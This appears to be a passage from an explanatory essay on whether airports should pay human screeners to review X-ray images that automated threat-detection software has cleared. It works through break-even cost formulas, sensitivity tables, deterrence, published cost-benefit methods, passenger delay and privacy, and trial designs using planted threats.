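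One reason may be that many of the projected images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from older single-view machines. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or a scenario that no attacker would choose. These problems affected 8% of the images with a threat projected into a bag and 65% of those with loose items in a tray. Screeners could end up looking for the flaws instead of the threats.

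Stored images of whole bags would help, because staff can discard the unrealistic ones beforehand. They can also include harmless bags, which would allow false alarms to be measured. The airport's TIP data contained no usable false alarm rate, so a higher score could mean only that screeners were more willing to stop bags.

The machines in this study had no automatic explosives detection, so the scores describe screeners working alone. In a lane with detection software, the scores would depend on when the system adds the projected threat. If it adds the threat after the software has analysed the bag, the software appears to have missed every projected threat. But it would have found most of them easily, and these may also be easier for people to find. If so, the score would exaggerate how many of the software's real misses a screener can catch.

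Alarm-only viewing also slows data collection. At the airport's projection rate of 2.9%, a screener must view about 3,450 bags to see 100 projected threats. A screener who views only the 20% of images with an alarm would need five times as much passenger traffic to see the same number, unless the airport raised the rate.

Trials in working lanes can measure viewing times, searches, staff hours and queues under realistic conditions, but they provide almost no information about hit rates unless the airport also plants threats.

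### When review pays for itself

A human check pays for itself if the losses it prevents, averaged over all bags, exceed its cost per bag:

p × ΔH × L > c

Here p is prevalence, ΔH is the increase in the hit rate, L is the average loss when a threat gets through, and c is the added cost per bag. Prevalence must count only bags that someone intends to use in an attack, because stopping a prohibited item such as a forgotten pocket knife prevents little harm.

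With the hypothetical screeners used earlier, having people view only the images that the machine has cleared raises the hit rate from 90% to 94% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 12.7%. If a screener costs $40 an hour and needs 8 seconds per image, viewing an image costs 8.9 cents. The machine clears 90% of bags, so viewing costs an average of 8 cents per bag. If each search costs $2, the extra false alarms add 2.7% of $2, or 5.4 cents per bag, for a total of 13.4 cents.

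If each missed threat costs $1 billion on average, the check breaks even when

p = 0.134 / (0.04 × 1,000,000,000)

which is about one threat in 300 million bags. In a country that screens a billion cabin bags a year, the check would cost $134 million a year. It would need to face three or four attempted attacks a year and prevent a billion-dollar loss about once every seven and a half years.

Publicly known attempts to carry a bomb through a checkpoint are much rarer than three or four a year, even worldwide. On these numbers the check looks too expensive, but the result is very sensitive to some of the inputs.

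| Change to the example | Added cost per bag | Check breaks even at one threat in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 cents | 300 million bags |
| A missed threat costs $100 million | 13.4 cents | 30 million bags |
| A missed threat costs $10 billion | 13.4 cents | 3 billion bags |
| Errors have a correlation of 0.2, so the check adds 1.1 points | 13.4 cents | 82 million bags |
| The machine has a 97% hit rate and 2% false alarms, so the check adds 1.2 points | 14.6 cents | 82 million bags |
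| Each image takes 15 seconds | 20.4 cents | 196 million bags |
| Each search costs $10 | 35 cents | 114 million bags |

The assumed loss affects the answer most because nobody can narrow it down very far. Wages and viewing times are easy to measure, and plausible errors in them change the answer much less. The added hit rate falls in between. An estimate of it can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, but an airport can measure it.

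The same rule applies to the opposite kind of review, in which screeners may clear the machine's alarms. In the earlier example, this review lowered the hit rate from 90% to 76.5% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 3%. If screeners spend 15 seconds on each alarmed image, it saves about 12 cents per bag, mostly by avoiding searches. The saving outweighs the lost detections only if fewer than about one in 1.1 billion bags contains a threat.

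An authority that accepts all these inputs and thinks there is one threat in 600 million bags should search every alarmed bag and leave the cleared images unviewed. If it thinks threats are more common than one in 300 million, it should add a human check of the cleared images. It should let screeners clear alarms to save searches only if it thinks threats are rarer than one in 1.1 billion. Real inputs would move these boundaries, but an authority would probably still be wrong to pay people to check cleared bags while letting them dismiss explosives alarms.

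If one bag in 500 contains an everyday prohibited item, such as a forgotten pocket knife, and the hit rates are the same, the human check costs about $1,700 for each additional item it finds, which is a lot for such a minor item.

### Deterrence and imperfect searches

The rule above treats prevalence as fixed, but screening may deter attacks. Price told Rahmanan that nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. He also noted that when the United States introduced universal screening in January 1973, hijackings of American carriers fell from 26 in one year to two in the next. Screening alone may not explain the drop, and the effect of starting to screen passengers is little evidence of what a second look would add for bags that a machine already screens.

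A simple extension shows how much deterrence could matter. If the check causes a share d of attackers to give up, the benefit per bag becomes

pL[ΔH + d(1 − H₁)]

H₁ is the hit rate with the check, and p is the prevalence without the check. If the check deters a fifth of attackers, its benefit rises by 30%. If it deters all of them, the benefit is two and a half times as large, because the machine would have stopped 90% of them without the check. Deterrence matters much more where the checkpoint is weak. If the machine stopped only half of all threats and the check still added four percentage points to the hit rate, deterring all attackers would multiply the benefit by 12.5.

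Review deters attackers only if they believe it makes them more likely to be caught. Passengers usually can't tell whether anyone is looking at their bag's image, especially when the screener is in another building. Some attackers may also switch targets instead of giving up, in which case society avoids less than the full loss.

The example also assumes that officers find every threat in the bags they search. If they find only 80%, the human check adds 3.2 percentage points instead of four, and the break-even point moves to one threat in 240 million bags. The money might then do more good if spent on longer searches. Suppose that doubling the time spent on each search raised the share of threats found from 80% to 90%. For the machine's alarms alone, this would cost 20 cents per bag and stop another nine percent of threats, or about two cents per percentage point, compared with four for the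 human check.

### Two published methods

In a guidebook published by the non-profit National Safe Skies Alliance, Holden and colleagues describe a procedure for airports considering AI. The airport lists all costs and benefits, converts future amounts to present values, and calculates the return on investment. The worked example covers software that monitors doors and gates, not baggage screening.

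In that example, the system costs $100,000 at the start and $20,000 a year to run, and it saves about $56,000 a year. Over five years, with future money discounted at 12% a year, the savings exceed the costs by $29,773. The guidebook's 40% return is based on undiscounted amounts. With discounting, the return is about 17%.

The guidebook recommends testing how sensitive such results are, and this one is quite sensitive. If the annual savings were 15% lower, the project would only break even. The largest saving, $40,000, comes from moving an officer from watching screens to patrolling for four hours per shift, which may be useful but doesn't remove the officer's pay from the airport's costs.

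A bigger problem for bag screening is that the guidebook treats better security as an intangible benefit, which managers consider only after the calculation. A human check of cleared bags has hardly any other benefit. For ten lanes handling 2,000 bags an hour, the example above would show a loss of $268 an hour and no benefit. By the same method, removing the check would always look profitable. The procedure is useful for comparing suppliers or budgeting for staff, but it can't determine whether review is worthwhile.

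Mark Stewart, an Australian civil engineer, and John Mueller, an American political scientist, estimate the security benefit of a measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack by the resulting loss and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. They then compare this benefit with the measure's cost. Since nobody knows the probability of an attack, they calculate how high it would have to be for the measure to break even.

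A 2011 study of American body scanners assumed an annual cost of $1.2 billion, a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion per attack, and a risk reduction of 5% to 10%. It used simulations to account for the uncertainty in these figures. On average, the scanners were worth their cost only if more than one attack every two years would have succeeded without them. To be 90% sure that they were worth their cost, the rate had to be 1.6 to 3.3 such attacks a year.

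Their attack probability excludes bombs that fail to explode and plots that other security measures would stop. The prevalence in the bag example counts them, so the loss must be an average over all missed threats, including those that cause no damage. If only one missed bomb in three worked, an average loss of $1 billion would mean a loss of $3 billion per successful attack.

In Stewart and Mueller's terms, the human check removes 40% of the remaining risk from cabin bags, because it catches four of every ten threats that the machine misses. With a billion bags a year and a loss of $1 billion per successful attack, the check breaks even if one attack every three years would succeed without it. With a loss of $26 billion, the middle of their range, it breaks even at one attack every 78 years. A reasonable person could therefore reject the check if they expected a loss of $1 billion but accept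 it if they expected $26 billion.

Their approach also encourages comparison with other ways to spend the money. In 2008 they estimated the cost per life saved at $180 million for air marshals and $800,000 for reinforced cockpit doors. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Rahmanan that cockpit doors and passengers who fight back have been the most important improvements since 2001. But neither stops a bomb, so they reduce the loss from a missed knife much more than from a missed explosive.

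Spending on equipment is another alternative. Jacobson (2026) gives prices of up to $800,000 for a CT scanner and $65,000 for an older X-ray machine in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*. Over ten years, in a lane that screens 200 trays an hour for 12 hours a day, the difference comes to about 8 cents per tray before maintenance, roughly what it costs to have a person look at each image.

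Jacobson, who helped design TSA's PreCheck programme for vetted passengers, wants to reserve CT scanners for the passengers TSA knows least about. The break-even rule supports targeting human review in a similar way. If threats were ten times rarer among vetted passengers, a human check could be worthwhile in ordinary lanes but wasteful in PreCheck lanes. This targeting works only if the vetting is good and attackers cannot easily get through it.

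### Delay, privacy and unequal false alarms

Neither method counts passengers' time separately, though an analyst can add it to the cost. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour. If each extra search delays the bag's owner by five minutes, that adds about 7 cents per bag. If the viewing also makes every passenger wait ten seconds longer, that adds another 8 cents. The two delays together double the cost of the check to about 28 cents per bag and move the break-even point to one threat in 140 million bags.

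Privacy is harder to price, and an extra search exposes much more than an image does. An authority could ask passengers what they would pay to avoid each kind of intrusion, but it may be more honest to report how many images were viewed and how many bags were opened alongside the monetary result.

An average false alarm rate can also hide the fact that some passengers face more false alarms than others. Body scanners have alarmed more often on some passengers, including those with religious headwear. Officers at one airport also mentioned baggy clothes and sequins, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Bag screening could show similar patterns if some passengers regularly carry medical equipment, religious objects or unfamiliar food.

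Suppose that nine passengers in ten face a false alarm rate of 10% and the tenth faces 37%. The average is 12.7%, as in the example, so the break-even rule gives the same answer as if everyone faced that rate. But over ten flights, most passengers would have one unnecessary search on average, while the other tenth would have almost four. Human review might reduce this inequality if screeners recognise the harmless objects, or worsen it if they are prejudiced. A trial should therefore record false alarms by type of bag and, where the law allows, by group of passengers.

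### Trials that would measure a review requirement

An airport where screeners still view every image can test automatic clearing without putting anyone at risk. The software records which bags it would have cleared, while the screeners continue to make the decisions. The airport sends planted threats through the lane and checks whether the software would have cleared each one and whether the screener caught it.

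With the hypothetical rates used earlier, 1,000 planted threats would divide as follows.

| | Screener would stop the bag | Screener would clear the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Software would stop the bag | 765 | 135 |
| Software would clear the bag | 40 | 60 |

A human check of the bags that the software clears adds 40 stopped threats, the ones that only the screener stops. If screeners could also clear the software's alarms, the airport would lose the 135 stops that only the software makes. A comparison of total hit rates would mix these two effects.

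Comparing both results for the same bag is also much more precise than comparing separate lanes. With 1,000 threats, the estimated gain of four percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. Using separate lanes with 1,000 threats in each would require twice as many tests, and the margin would still be about 2.4 points. Both the software and the screener must examine the threats, so the airport would need physical test bags or stored images of whole bags, rather than threat images added after the software has finished.

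Screeners may behave differently when they can see the software's boxes or know that it has already cleared a bag. A second stage should therefore switch lanes between the two arrangements in randomly chosen hours, with staff fully informed. This stage would also measure queues, searches and staff hours, and the random switching would help separate the effect of review from that of busy periods such as Monday mornings.

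The authority should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the check. Rearranging the break-even rule gives the minimum:

ΔH = c / (pL)

If one bag in 500 million contains a threat and missing it would cause a $1 billion loss, a human check that costs 13.4 cents per bag must raise the detection rate by at least 6.7 percentage points to justify its cost. Stating this threshold before a trial makes it harder to call any improvement a success or any shortfall a failure.

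After an airport moves to alarm-only viewing, it can keep measuring by having people review a random sample of cleared bags. In the example, reviewing 2% of them costs about a quarter of a cent per bag, averaged over all bags screened. Such a sample is informative only about common prohibited items.

Suppose again that one bag in 500 contains such an item and the software misses 10% of them. Viewing a sample of 45,000 cleared images would take 100 hours and cost about $4,000, and the sample would include about ten missed items. Screeners who catch 40% of the software's misses would find four. The airport could estimate the total by dividing four by the catch rate measured with planted threats, but with so few finds, the true number in the sample could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26. Searching the same bags by hand would cost $90,000 and find nearly all ten if the officers were thorough.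 A sensible programme would have people view a large sample of images and open a small share of the bags, including bags that looked harmless on the screen.
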